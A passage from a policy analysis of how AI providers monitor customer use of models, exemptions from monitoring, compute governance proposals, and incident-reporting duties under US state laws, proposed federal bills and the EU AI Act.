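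Other proposals apply to computing power instead of finished models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make cloud companies identify their customers, log their use and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they hadn't verified. This suits training a new model, which takes a long time and a lot of hardware, but is less suited to a law firm's daily questions. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that checks on the use of models have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many from software, and intrude more on users' privacy than checks on training do.

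Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern the use of models and found that companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The ratings are partly judgement, although a second assessor who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The finding is a reason for caution about monitoring that the customer controls, which is weakest when the customer is the one misusing the model.

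Companies have adopted some of these ideas in their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to run identity checks on users with "high output needs" and to cap how many requests they can make. That plan subjects heavy users to more scrutiny, whereas under Microsoft's and Google's rules a large customer is more likely to qualify for less. OpenAI applies stricter refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it considers higher risk. This could reduce the need to log other accounts, but only if the provider can recognise a risky account before the misuse happens.

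Some proposals would also have developers report misuse to the government. A Republican congressman introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the US House in June 2026. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the rules cover and would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders.

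The seven days would begin when the developer discovered the problem, so an exemption could reduce the number of reports without breaking the rule. Suppose two providers each have 100 serious cases of misuse. At the detection rates in the example, a provider with full monitoring would report 60 and one that exempted every customer would report 10, so the second would look safer. Providers could make the figures easier to interpret by also reporting how much of their traffic comes from exempt customers.

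### What the law requires

No major law on advanced AI directly requires a provider to monitor every customer's use or specifically forbids it to exempt some customers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari compared this threshold with a since-revoked American one and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none of the three attached duties to how people later use the model.

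| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days in most cases | Optional |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Reporting required | Required |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Depends on severity | Not a general requirement of the Act |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in 2026. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws rest on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for assessing and reducing severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same basic duties in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply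 with the EU AI Act.

These duties could limit exemptions indirectly. If a developer's framework relies on monitoring to prevent cyberattacks, the developer should have to explain how the framework still works for customers whose usage it doesn't store. An outside evaluator in Illinois could ask for the same explanation. But a developer that wrote its framework to allow exemptions might grant many of them and still comply with the law.

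The US state laws also focus on very large disasters. CSIS reports that they define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than $1 billion in damage. Misuse that caused $50 million of harm could therefore fall outside the main risks a framework has to address. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the example with the stronger model, a single exemption causes $5 million of expected harm a year, so even a provider that was certain to be fined would not bear the full cost.

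The EU AI Act requires organisations that use AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some systems for choosing job applicants, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A company could therefore have zero data retention (ZDR) from its model provider and still have to keep logs. These logs help people reconstruct what a system did, but the duty to keep them doesn't require the model provider to look for misuse.

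According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to advanced chips as of July 2026. Congress was considering a bill that would let the government do so. If new rules banned particular uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, cloud companies would need a way to check what their customers were doing. That could make full exemptions harder to offer, at least to customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

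A Senate draft bill reported in September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care generally means taking reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Under such a duty, a court might ask whether a provider had a good reason to stop monitoring a customer, and the provider would need a record of how it made the decision.
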